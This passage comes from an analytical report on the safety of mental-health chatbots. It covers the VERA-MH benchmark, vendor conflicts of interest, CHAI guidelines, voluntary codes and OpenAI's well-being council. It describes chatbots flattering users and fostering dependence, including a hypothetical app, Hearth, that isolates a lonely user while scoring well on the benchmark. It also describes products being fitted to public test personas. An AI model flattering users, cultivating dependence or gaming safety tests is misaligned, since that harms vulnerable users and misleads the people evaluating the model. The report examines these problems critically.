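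These are good results for such a difficult subject, but the averages hide some serious errors. When the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between the best rating and the worst, because one answer can decide the whole rating. The AI judges also missed 15% to 23% of the cases in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, and in a safety test those misses may matter more than the overall agreement.

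The simulated users were a weaker point. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at 2.9 out of 5, and the users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in only 37% of ratings. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so it matters whether the simulation includes enough of them.

The chatbots missed signs of risk entirely in only 1.5% of ratings on detection. But in 53% of ratings on confirming risk, clinicians found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In 15% of ratings on guiding users to care, it had given no valid 24-hour crisis resource. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a similar pattern from research shared with TIME, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

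All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did all ten authors, who also held equity in the company. Spring Health alone funded the study. One author, the company's president and co-founder Adam Chekroud, also reported holding equity in UnitedHealthcare, which employs a member of the council. Bentley and colleagues disclose all this, acknowledge that their clinicians' shared employer, training and culture may have inflated the agreement, and call for validation by outsiders.

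The conversations, the ratings and the code are public, so a sceptic could recompute the figures or ask other clinicians to rate the same conversations. This helps guard against false results. But high agreement shows only that the judge applies Spring Health's rubric much as the company's clinicians do, not that the rubric covers the right things.

### From 76 to 82

Spring Health has also run VERA-MH on its own AI, which helps members organise their thoughts before their first session with a therapist. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, by Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports an initial score of 76 out of 100. Mathew says the results pointed to a weakness in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing the member over to a human clinician. The team added more supportive, evidence-based guidance for those seconds, and the score rose to 82.

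This may well have made the product safer. Someone in crisis who has to wait for a clinician is better off with something useful to do than with a blank screen. But the rubric also rewards this kind of guidance, since best practice on guiding users to human care includes offering evidence-based coping strategies. The same change could help a real person and fit the test. In general,

change in score = safer behaviour + better fit to the test + chance

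Better fit means improvement that appears only with this test's personas and judges. The conversations are new each time, but the personas are fixed and public. Belli and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that developers could end up fitting their products to those personas, and cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

The gap between 76% and 82% could also be partly due to chance. If the score were simply the percentage of 200 conversations that a product passed, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 points about 14% of the time. The real score may be steadier because it draws on five dimensions and the same personas, but Mathew gives no margin of error.

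An outside group could test the three explanations by writing 100 new personas, keeping them secret from Spring Health, and running the old and new versions of the product on each one several times. Clinicians from elsewhere would then rate the conversations without knowing which version produced them. If the new version still led by about six points, the improvement would be real. If the lead disappeared, most of the gain would have come from fitting the test or from luck.

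Mathew reports no check of this kind. The 2026 paper warns that a reported result leaves room for gaming and cherry-picking unless an independent party verifies the code version and the settings. By that standard, the 82 is unverified. Its meaning is also unclear. The concept paper called it "unwise to reduce safety to a single score", and Mathew doesn't explain how 20 numbers became one.

Spring Health deserves some credit for publishing its earlier score of 76 as well as the later 82. A company that tests itself can usually keep a poor first result private. But readers can't tell how many other runs there were, which is a problem with any vendor that grades its own product, however honest it is.

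Mathew says that even the first version outperformed general-purpose chatbots. This is plausible, but it compares a tool built for one narrow job with chatbots that people also use for homework and cooking. It doesn't help an employer choose between Spring Health and another mental health company. Mathew still concludes that employers and health plans should offer AI tools designed by clinicians and suicide prevention experts instead of general-purpose ones, and the page invites readers to book a demo. Mathew's article thus uses the findings on commercial chatbots as a sales argument, although Hawrilenko had described them as "not about ranking systems or passing judgment".

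### What a high score can miss

The rubric covers sycophancy and dependence only in conversations that contain possible signs of suicide risk. In those conversations, a chatbot can fail for over-validating a user or for encouraging reliance on AI over human help. If there are no such signs, the judge marks the dimensions "not relevant" and stops.

Even in the conversations that count, clinicians in the validation study gave the worst rating because of overly validating statements only once in 270 ratings. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the user's side in everyday disputes far more readily. The two studies measured different things, and it is good news if chatbots rarely endorse suicidal thinking. But a chatbot can evidently do well on this part of the test and still agree too readily about other things.

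The test would also miss harm that builds up over time, because the judge considers each conversation separately and the chatbot has no memory of earlier ones. A hypothetical companion app called Hearth would get top marks on all five dimensions if it responded to every hint of suicide by asking about it directly, giving a crisis line, encouraging the user to call somebody they trust and reminding them that it is an AI.

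Dana, who uses Hearth, is lonely but not suicidal. Every evening she complains about her friends, and Hearth takes her side. After a few weeks it tells her that nobody else understands her as well as it does. When she mentions having dinner with her sister, it says the evening will feel long without her. Six months later she talks to Hearth for three hours a night and rarely sees her sister.

None of this would lower Hearth's score, because Dana's conversations contain no suicide risk, her growing dependence shows only over many weeks, and the test doesn't count hours of use. The company could truthfully advertise an excellent result on a clinically validated safety test. It also wouldn't need to have planned the difference in behaviour, since Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to treat different users differently.

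The evidence suggests that Spring Health did not leave sycophancy and dependence out of the test to protect itself. Mill Brown, its chief medical officer, told TechTarget that most general-purpose models are designed to maximise the time people spend with them and to reinforce what people want to hear. If the company had wanted to embarrass ChatGPT, it would have tested for both problems, and its own tool, which members use before a therapy session, would probably have done well on them.

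More likely, the test covers suicide risk and leaves out flattery and dependence because suicide risk is more urgent and easier to define. Clinicians broadly agree on how to respond to a suicidal person, but not on how much a chatbot should agree with someone who is angry with her sister. Companies that sell long conversations gain most from the omission, and they didn't write the test. Spring Health may not fill this gap soon. Brown listed self-harm, harm to others, harm from others and support for vulnerable groups as future topics, and the concept paper mentions psychosis. Sycophancy can be dangerous in psychosis, but none of these topics covers ordinary flattery or dependence.

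### The case for letting a vendor write the test

When Spring Health released VERA-MH, no regulator offered a comparable test. Digital Health Insights mentions an earlier voluntary framework, FAITA-Mental Health (2024), which covers six areas, including safety and crisis management. But VERA-MH is automated, so a developer can repeat it with every new model. The need was also pressing. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. Waiting for an author with no commercial interest might have taken years, and a company that employs clinicians had the expertise and a reason to pay for the work.

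Spring Health also gave outsiders ways to correct the test. It invited comments for 60 days, published the code and expanded the personas from 10 to 100. A run costs $220, so a competitor that thinks the test is biased can easily try to prove it. Some council members have also criticised the industry. Vasan's Stanford lab worked with Common Sense Media (2025) on an assessment that found leading chatbots unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, and De Freitas's farewell study was critical of companion apps.

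The researchers also defend the narrow scope, arguing that a test of one clearly defined problem is more meaningful than a vague test of mental health safety in general. They are right, but the argument only works if people who use the score remember what it covers. VERA-MH's full name doesn't help, because "Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health" suggests a broader test. Bentley and colleagues warn against using the test as a comprehensive certification, while Mathew calls it a "safety standard for mental health AI".

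Open code protects better against errors than against omissions. A critic can find a badly worded question and suggest a correction, but adding a test of dependence would require new personas, weeks-long conversations and agreement on what counts as harm. Spring Health also hosts the official version.

Independent validation would strengthen the defence, but Bentley and colleagues still listed it as a next step in their 2026 study. The OECD's public catalogue of AI tools includes an entry titled *VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health)*, which shows no use cases. The OECD also states that it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue, so the listing is no substitute for a replication.

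### Rival tests

Other companies have written tests too. Sword Health, which also sells care, developed MindEval with clinical psychologists and used it to assess 12 models in simulated therapy conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop. OpenAI argues that most existing tests focus on emergencies and neglect everyday conversations about stress and relationships. That is a fair criticism of VERA-MH, but OpenAI has the same conflict of interest as a competitor that Spring Health has, since a company with a billion weekly users has its own reasons to favour a test of general helpfulness.

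Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation that sells neither therapy nor a chatbot, published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions, and scored 14 behaviours related to suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania. A working group of more than 30 clinical experts helped define those behaviours. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. The rate of reinforcement is close to a measure of dangerous sycophancy, which shows that a simulated test can include such a measure.

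Transluce relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access, and OpenAI and Anthropic also gave it anonymised information about how people use their chatbots. It published a template of its legal agreements with the three companies and a detailed disclosure of the conditions it worked under. Readers can therefore examine how far the companies could influence the results, which they could not do for the council from Spring Health's announcements.

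The broadest alternative comes from several universities and institutes, including the MIT Media Lab, which ran the earlier ChatGPT trial with OpenAI. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, covering areas such as emotional health, relationships and personal agency, and tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models were generally good at emotional support but weak at supporting users' own learning and agency, so a test of emotional support alone would have made them look better.

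The models' rankings also changed with the choice of benchmarks and the weight given to each. A company that can choose the weights can come out ahead without falsifying a result. University researchers have to choose weights too, but they have less to gain from a particular winner.

| Test | Who led it | Sells chatbots or care? | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health | Yes | Suicide risk in adults |
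| MindEval | Sword Health | Yes | Therapy conversations |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | Yes | Everyday and serious mental health conversations |
| Mental health evaluation | Transluce | No | Suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania |
| ImpactBench | MIT Media Lab and others | No | Effects on users' lives and wellbeing |

Researchers have also looked for subtler harm in smaller samples. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) describes an audit in *Nature Medicine* of 810 conversations, in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. The argument that VERA-MH had no public alternative was fairly strong in October 2025 but is much weaker now.

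### Getting buyers and lawmakers to adopt it

In a February 2026 press release, *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*, Spring Health urges employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the VERA-MH standard when they make decisions about AI. Digital Health Insights compares this to HITRUST, a private security certification that became a common requirement in healthcare after large organisations adopted it.

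A requirement like this would give Spring Health an advantage, because its product has already been through the test and its staff know the rubric better than anyone. The advantage might not last, since competitors can run the test cheaply and make the same improvements. The effect on buyers could last longer, because a benefits manager who has a score out of 100 for "safety" may see no need for a second test that covers dependence.

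The company has also approached Congress. In *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health*, Wood, a deputy general counsel at Spring Health, welcomed the House of Representatives' passage of a children's online safety bill that includes rules for chatbots. She urged the Senate to strengthen disclosure requirements so that people can see whether an AI system has undergone an evaluation based on clinical standards. She offered VERA-MH as one model, but acknowledged that it covers only adults at risk of suicide and that young people need a separate standard.

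Wood asked for disclosure, not for a law that makes VERA-MH compulsory. Disclosure would be useful, but much would depend on what companies had to disclose. If the law required them only to state that they had used a clinically grounded test, Hearth could comply without changing how it treats Dana.

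## Who writes the voluntary guidelines, and do such guidelines hold?

VERA-MH tests one kind of conversation and mostly leaves out flattery and dependence, which a broader guideline for developers could cover. On 23 July 2026, the non-profit Coalition for Health AI released a best-practice guide and a testing framework for wellness apps (CHAI, 2026). The framework is a public list of methods for evaluating a product. A working group of CHAI members wrote both documents in about six months.

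### The people behind the CHAI guide

CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* (2026) lists the group's seven leads and their employers. The July announcement thanks 16 people, including four of the leads, so the two sources name 19 people in all.

| Type of employer | Leads | Other named members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells mental health support or related AI | Headspace, GiveCare, Wayhaven | Slingshot AI, Spring Health, Canary Speech |
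| Patient and advocacy groups | Mental Health America (two people), National Health Council | None |
| Universities and health systems | None (but the Wayhaven lead also has a post at Stanford) | UC Irvine (two people), UC San Francisco, Utah, Yale and Hartford HealthCare, Endeavor Health |
| Other companies | Zelis | Healthcare Performance Group (two people), iBPM |

About a third of the people named in CHAI's *Contributors* work for companies with a product in or near this market, as do three of the seven leads. The list includes only those who asked to be named, so the group was probably larger.

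Nobody on the guide's author list works for a companion app, or for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The guide applies mainly to apps built for wellness, and only to adults. Companies such as Headspace and Slingshot AI therefore helped write advice for products like their own. The companies with the clearest incentive to prolong conversations did not help write the guide and fall outside its main scope.

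### Good advice on dependence, but no way to measure it

CHAI reports that unhealthy attachment, dependence and some signs of crisis often emerged over many chats rather than in a single one, so it recommends testing for them over time. Such testing would help with Hearth, the hypothetical companion app whose user Dana slowly gave up her friends while every conversation passed VERA-MH. CHAI also tells developers to base a product's limits on how people use it, not on its marketing, and to avoid relying on a single score.

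This advice is inconvenient for vendors. Testing over months is expensive, and an app would have to plan for any users who come to it with serious illness. If the companies in the group tried to weaken the advice, there is no sign of it in these recommendations.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* is weaker. Its 25 entries range from usability questionnaires to cost per year of healthy life, but none measures sycophancy or tracks a user's dependence over weeks or months, although the guide recommends tracking dependence this way.

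Several entries treat engagement as a good sign. One satisfaction score, used to compare text with avatars, counts "willingness to engage in future use" in a product's favour, though developers are also meant to watch for over-reliance. FAITA, the 2024 rubric for mental health tools, counts retention towards a product's credibility. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that told them they were right, so a sycophantic app could gain points on measures like these. The clearest warning against this is in a section on costs, where CHAI tells developers not to infer health benefits from engagement or satisfaction alone.

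Some entries would catch sycophancy indirectly. One scores how well a chatbot uses the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, including spotting distorted thinking. A chatbot that told the woman with the forgotten birthday "someone who loved you would never forget" would score badly, because it endorses a distortion instead of questioning it. But a developer can instead choose an entry that measures how strongly replies communicate empathy, with no penalty for overdoing it.

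Commercial influence could explain these gaps, but so could the way the group searched for measures. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* lists "safety", "bias", "harm" and "misclassification" among the search terms for its literature review, but not "sycophancy", "dependence" or "engagement". Members could also submit measures their own organisations used, which CHAI merged and anonymised. This may have encouraged companies to share internal methods, but readers cannot check whether a vendor proposed a measure that suits its own product.

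### Suggestions without penalties

Developers don't have to follow CHAI's framework, and CHAI encourages organisations to adapt it to their products. Many of the framework's entries state that no universal pass mark exists. The firmest instructions concern scientific method. For example, developers should not use a measure in a new setting without validating it again, or report the size of a symptom reduction on its own.

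MindEval, Sword Health's test of therapy conversations, is one of the few tests with a suggested pass mark. It scores models from 1 to 6, and CHAI proposes 4 as a practical threshold for review. The published averages ran from 2.16 to 3.83, so every model tested would have fallen short. Developers who ignore the threshold face no penalty from CHAI.

CHAI's public registry of AI products is the closest thing to enforcement. CHAI advises organisations to consult the framework when they submit a product or look for one. An employer could refuse to buy an app that reported no results, which would give companies that sell to employers some reason to follow the framework. People who download an app for themselves are unlikely to check the registry.

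### What psychologists asked for

Eight months earlier, the American Psychological Association had published blunter advice. Its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) makes eight recommendations for the public, clinicians, developers, legislators and researchers.

| Subject | CHAI | American Psychological Association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Asks how to make apps engaging without encouraging dependence | Compares design for engagement to the infinite scroll of social media |
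| Sycophancy | No measure of it | Tells developers to limit it |
| Dependence | Recommends testing over many conversations | Recommends break reminders, limited memory and fewer humanlike features |
| Outside checks | Lists the association's advisory as a checklist | Calls for independent audits before release, then continuing human review of sample conversations |
| Children | Outside the guide's scope | Calls for special safeguards and independent testing |
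| Enforcement | None | None of its own, but asks legislators for new rules |

The two documents agree more than the table shows. CHAI's framework lists the advisory among its 25 entries and describes it as a "production readiness checklist", which includes independent audits. A company that followed the framework in full would have to hire an outside auditor. But CHAI offers the checklist as one choice among many, while the association says developers "must" have the audit.

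The association has interests of its own. It represents psychologists, who compete with chatbots for patients and could find work advising the companies that make them. In its advisory, the association tells people not to replace a qualified professional with an app, tells developers to involve psychologists throughout development, and asks legislators to fund training for mental health workers and broaden insurance coverage. The advice may be good, but following it would also benefit psychologists. This is the rivalry conflict again, and it creates different incentives from a chatbot company's revenue conflict. The association earns nothing when a user talks to a chatbot for longer, so it has no financial reason to overlook sycophancy, but it does have some reason to exaggerate the danger.

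The description of many chatbots as "designed to validate and agree" may be slightly exaggerated. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that excessive agreement can also be an unplanned result of training. The proposal to limit a chatbot's memory is debatable too. A chatbot whose memory is erased each night is less likely to feel like a friend, but it also can't detect that a user has stopped mentioning her sister. Following CHAI's advice to look for dependence over many conversations requires someone to keep a record of them.

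Some evidence suggests that companies use such advice voluntarily. GiveCare, which employs one of CHAI's leads, writes in its *Advisory on GenAI and Mental Health* that the association's warnings inform its "tone calibration and sycophancy guardrails". This is the company's description of its own product, so it shows that the association's advice reached a developer but not that the chatbot flatters people less.

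### Risks that experts can't agree on

A group that works by consensus tends to leave out whatever its members disagree about. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, show how much disagreement there is. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and read over 100 policy documents to see how US rules treat comparable products and services.

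The experts compared chatbots with products that regulators already understand. A chatbot that promises relief from a specific condition is like an over-the-counter drug, and its makers should prove that it is safe and works. A chatbot that only promises to help healthy people feel better is like a nutritional supplement. The experts worried less about whether this second kind works than about whether people overuse it or use it in place of professional care or friends.

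Most wellness apps make promises like those of dietary supplements. Yet CHAI's framework has entries for symptom reduction, therapy technique and cost savings, and none for whether users see less of their friends. By these experts' priorities, the framework is most detailed about the risks that matter less for the products it covers.

Several interviewees from industry asked for measures of overuse and displacement, and said that reducing these risks often conflicts with a company's financial interests. One, a co-founder of a mental health sensing company, said that patients "are rarely the customer" of digital treatment software. Another, who advises health start-ups, thought outright scams were rare, but described how a company that wants to offer a free product needs advertising to pay for it, and then needs people to use it more. The adviser had not yet seen this happen with wellness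 products, but thought it could.

The experts split over whether benefits for many users can justify severe harm to a few. Most from medicine, health policy and health technology thought the benefits could, if the company disclosed the risk. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, which has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a potentially fatal skin reaction. Experts in ethics and human-centred design were much more reluctant. One asked whether it was really the best we could do to accept a child's suicide because most users were fine.

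The drug comparison has a weakness when applied to sycophancy. A doctor who prescribes lamotrigine warns the patient, watches for a rash and can stop the drug. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often a chatbot's flattery does serious harm, and users may not notice the early signs of harm because they often mistake flattery for objectivity.

The experts also disagreed about supplement-like chatbots. Some saw nothing wrong with an ineffective tool that harmed nobody. Others thought a tool of such limited use was not a responsible product, particularly when its makers judged it mainly by asking users how it was going.

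Opinions often followed professional background, so the membership of a working group can affect its conclusions even if nobody has a financial conflict. A panel of clinicians and health technologists might accept a risk that a panel of ethicists would reject. Cooper and colleagues' sample leans towards start-ups and contains no patients or users, and the researchers build wellness chatbots themselves. The sample is a good guide to what experts disagree about, but not to how common each view is.

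### The same names on different lists

Some of the same people have helped to write several of these documents.

| Person | Role in CHAI's group | Other roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ashleigh Golden | Lead | Co-founder of Wayhaven; academic post at Stanford; member of the American Psychological Association's panel; co-author of FAITA |
| Kate Bentley | Member | Employee of Spring Health; co-author of VERA-MH |
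| Stephen Schueller | Member | Professor at UC Irvine; affiliated with the Society for Digital Mental Health |
| Aimee Bailey | Lead (Zelis) | Lead of an earlier CHAI chatbot group, while at Nurse Approved |

The earlier group appears in CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups*. In March 2026, Schueller's society, the Society for Digital Mental Health, published its own paper, *AI Mental Health Care*, to inform decisions about AI "without promoting or discouraging specific technologies".

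The overlap matters most when one document cites another. CHAI's framework lists both FAITA and VERA-MH, and it suggests that employers ask vendors for VERA-MH scores and include questions based on the test in their purchasing documents. Buyers may see this as independent support for VERA-MH, Spring Health's test, even though one of its co-authors was in the group that made the list. The same is true of FAITA, although a rubric published in an academic journal earns little money for anyone.

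The lists also describe people inconsistently. CHAI's working group page lists Golden as an "Individual Contributor", while its announcement names her as co-founder and chief clinical officer of Wayhaven, a company that offers AI wellness coaching to students. The psychologists' panel lists only her Stanford post and does not show whether she already had a role at Wayhaven. Nothing suggests that she hid anything, since CHAI's announcement gives both positions. But someone who read only the working group's page would not learn that this lead had co-founded a company in the market.

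There is a good case for including people with commercial ties. Few researchers know both psychotherapy and language models well, and those who do get job offers from companies. If CHAI had excluded everybody with a commercial tie, it would have lost many of the people who have watched real users talk to these products for months. Such people are well placed to give the warning that dependence develops over many chats. Golden also makes the reasonable point in the announcement that the field has plenty of frameworks but no consensus. New bodies keep joining in. PATH's *Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission*, hosted by a global health organisation, is a recent example, and it will have to recruit from the same small field.

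This argument is a better reason to include vendors than to let them lead. A group can take evidence from a company's chief clinical officer and still let people who don't sell a product choose the measures.

### Stanford's report with Anthropic

General-purpose developers were missing from CHAI's list, but they took part in a workshop at Stanford on 17 November 2025. Anthropic helped organise it, and people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended, along with academics and advocacy groups such as Common Sense Media. The resulting report, *AI Companions* (2026), has five academic authors and two from Anthropic, Evan Frondorf and Ryn Linthicum.

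The Stanford report's main claim about scope goes against Anthropic's interest. CHAI treats companion apps as a separate product category, whereas the Stanford report calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". By this definition, Claude is a companion whenever somebody treats it as one, so Anthropic can't dismiss the risks as a problem only for Replika.

The paper argues that AI companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them, but leaves open whether companions do more good than harm. Participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a company should allow, how far it should restrict erotic role-play between adults and chatbots, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

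The proposed division of labour is more convenient for the companies. Legislators would set standards for age checks and liability, and academics would produce long-term evidence and shared benchmarks. Companies would build safeguards and be trusted to resist their own incentive to maximise engagement. The proposal also includes closer partnerships between companies and universities, because companies have the data and academics have more independence. OpenAI's trial with MIT shows that such partnerships can produce unflattering results, but an academic who will need a company's data again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

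### When do voluntary codes work?

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will follow a voluntary rule if

g < d × s

Breaking a voluntary guideline is unprofitable only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught that year, exceeds what the company would gain in a year by breaking it. In an earlier example, an advertising-funded business earned an extra $97,600 a month, or about $1.17 million a year, by making its chatbot more agreeable. If an auditor had a 1 in 10 chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $11.7 million. Without an auditor, the chance of being caught is close to zero, and hardly any penalty would be large enough.

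The formula is too pessimistic about some companies, because companies also employ people with consciences. But it fits the experience of other industries fairly well.

The best-known case is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the US chemical industry adopted after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the industry's trade association had to commit to codes of practice, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that didn't, and once the programme was running they reduced their emissions more slowly.

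Membership may have improved polluters' reputations without requiring much of them. Companies did not join at random, so dirtier companies might also have found it harder to improve for reasons unrelated to membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using differences in regulatory pressure that affected whether a company joined. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

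In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and appears on the news that evening, whereas pollution mainly harms other people, and the harm is slow and hard to trace. A voluntary programme can help a company do what is already in its interest, such as preventing explosions, but may do little about harm that falls on other people.

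For a chatbot company, a user's suicide after a conversation that a court can read is like an explosion at a chemical plant, while sycophancy is more like pollution. The experience of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, therefore suggests that voluntary guidelines will do more to improve crisis responses than to reduce sycophancy. Chemical companies at least had to report their toxic emissions by law, so King and Lenox could check on them, but no law requires chatbot companies to report how often their products flatter people.

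Nuclear power offers a more successful example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the institute announced the grades in front of the companies' chief executives, who had good reason to care because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. But peer pressure worked much better with a regulator behind it. The institute spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little effect. The owner's top managers left only after the federal regulator had shut the plant in 1987 and the institute had added its own harsh criticism.

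A company can keep a voluntary promise without solving the problem behind it, as British gambling companies did. In December 2018, with politicians calling for restrictions, they agreed to stop advertising on television during live sport before 9 p.m. from August 2019. They largely did so, and their trade body said that the number of betting adverts children saw in those periods had fallen by 97%. But the agreement didn't cover logos on shirts and pitch-side boards, or posts on social media. Rossi and colleagues at the University of Bristol counted nearly 11,000 gambling messages across broadcasts and social media over the opening weekend of the 2023 Premier League season. Similarly, a wellness company could keep a promise to show users a crisis line and remind them to take breaks, while its chatbot kept agreeing with everything they said.

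### Applying the lessons to emotional AI

Voluntary codes have worked best when outsiders could check on companies, companies faced consequences for breaking the code, and a regulator was ready to step in. Some of these conditions exist for emotional AI.

Outsiders such as Transluce and several universities test general-purpose chatbots. Outsiders can also test a wellness app with simulated users, as De Freitas and colleagues did with Flourish. But they can't see months of real conversations, where CHAI thinks dependence appears. The psychologists recommend continuing human review of sample conversations, which would fill this gap if companies let outsiders do it and users could consent.

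CHAI does not penalise companies for ignoring its guide. It could remove products from its registry, but this would affect only companies that had chosen to join. The nuclear institute had few members, who all depended on each other's reputation, whereas anyone can launch a wellness chatbot by writing a system prompt for a rented model, and a new app with no reputation has little to lose. Employers are the most likely source of a real penalty because they can cancel a contract worth far more than an individual subscription.

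The threat of law is much stronger. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, fears that inconsistent rules would burden companies without protecting children, and prefers industry standards, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) instead argues for legal duties over voluntary commitments, and cites claims that Character.AI's products contributed to several teenagers' suicides.

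Industry standards can work, as Ambrose hopes, but those in the nuclear industry worked because a regulator could close a plant. If legislators dropped their bills because of voluntary standards, companies would lose one of their main reasons to follow those standards.

Both pieces are mainly about children, but CHAI's guide covers only adults. The legal pressure is therefore strongest where the guide doesn't apply, though it may spread to chatbots used by adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists sycophancy and the prolonging of conversations among the design features associated with emotional risks. Neither is on CHAI's list of measures. But the report finds little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population. Until there is more evidence, legislators will find it hard to justify limiting how much a chatbot may agree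 with an adult, and companies have less reason to fear such a limit.

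## What power do clinical advisory boards have?

A clinical advisory board is a group of outside clinicians and researchers whom a company appoints to advise on its product. If the company gives them access to its records, they could, unlike outside testers, review months of a chatbot's real conversations and raise objections before a change reaches users. Whether this happens depends on the terms of their appointment.

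### The terms that matter

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite a warning from its own staff. If a board of psychologists had been advising the company that week, OpenAI could have ignored its warning too, unless the board had the power to delay the release.

Board members would have needed to see both that warning and the A/B results that favoured the update. A board that met every few months to watch a presentation would have heard about the update too late. Members would also have needed the power to delay the release, because the warning alone had not stopped it. Without that power, a right to publish their disagreement would have helped by alerting the public to the problem. Even requiring OpenAI to answer the board in writing would have had some value, because someone there would have had to give a reason for releasing a version that colleagues distrusted.

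How board members are appointed and paid affects whether they use their powers. A company that picks its advisers can also drop a difficult one, and members who value the fee or the access know this.

The best evidence on pay comes from medicine. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of 1,379 experts who advised the FDA on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Compared with experts who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the company's favour, and those who sat on its advisory board but no competitor's had 4.97 times the odds. If an expert without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Experts with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

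The pattern in these votes suggests that exclusive ties to one company are more worrying than commercial ties in general. The votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may recruit experts who already like their drugs. The experts were also advising a regulator, whereas a chatbot company's advisers mostly speak to the company in private.

Readers need an advisory board's written terms to know what it can do. When the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health tools, announced its advisory board, it stated that members would not choose which products to assess or take part in the evidence reviews. One member was a venture partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. These limits were meant to protect PHTI's verdicts from its advisers' interests, whereas a chatbot company's advisers need protection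 from the company's interests.

### OpenAI's council

OpenAI started consulting well-being experts informally in 2025. That September, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that a new council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". It introduced the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), and similarly wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI thereby accepts the blame for bad decisions, but its statements also mean that the council can't make or block decisions.

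*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) describes eight members with quite different views, which suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a council that would agree with everything. Andrew Przybylski had co-written research disputing that internet access harms mental health in general. Munmun De Choudhury had said that a bond with a machine can be better than no connection at all. David Mohr doubted that AI was ready to act as a therapist. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of the non-profit everyone.AI, had warned that children whose first social interactions are with "endlessly accommodating entities" may become unable to handle contradiction, a concern that applies directly to sycophancy.

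Some members had other interests in the field. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary co-founded Arcade Therapeutics, which makes digital games for mental health, and Robert Ross had advised a commission on OpenAI's non-profit arm. OpenAI did not say in either announcement whether it pays the council.

None of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, although dozens of experts in that field had urged OpenAI a month earlier to consult people like them. De Choudhury came closest, having worked on a 2023 study partly funded by a suicide prevention charity. The study found that chatbots offering therapy detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. OpenAI also had a separate network of more than 250 physicians, and the network's clinicians who worked on mental health covered crisis intervention. The lack of a specialist on the council may therefore have affected ChatGPT's replies less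 than the council's own discussions.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. According to Dataconomy, he also said the company had mitigated "serious mental health issues" linked to its products. The council had met once by then, mainly to get to know the product teams. The announcement also surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

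### A unanimous warning

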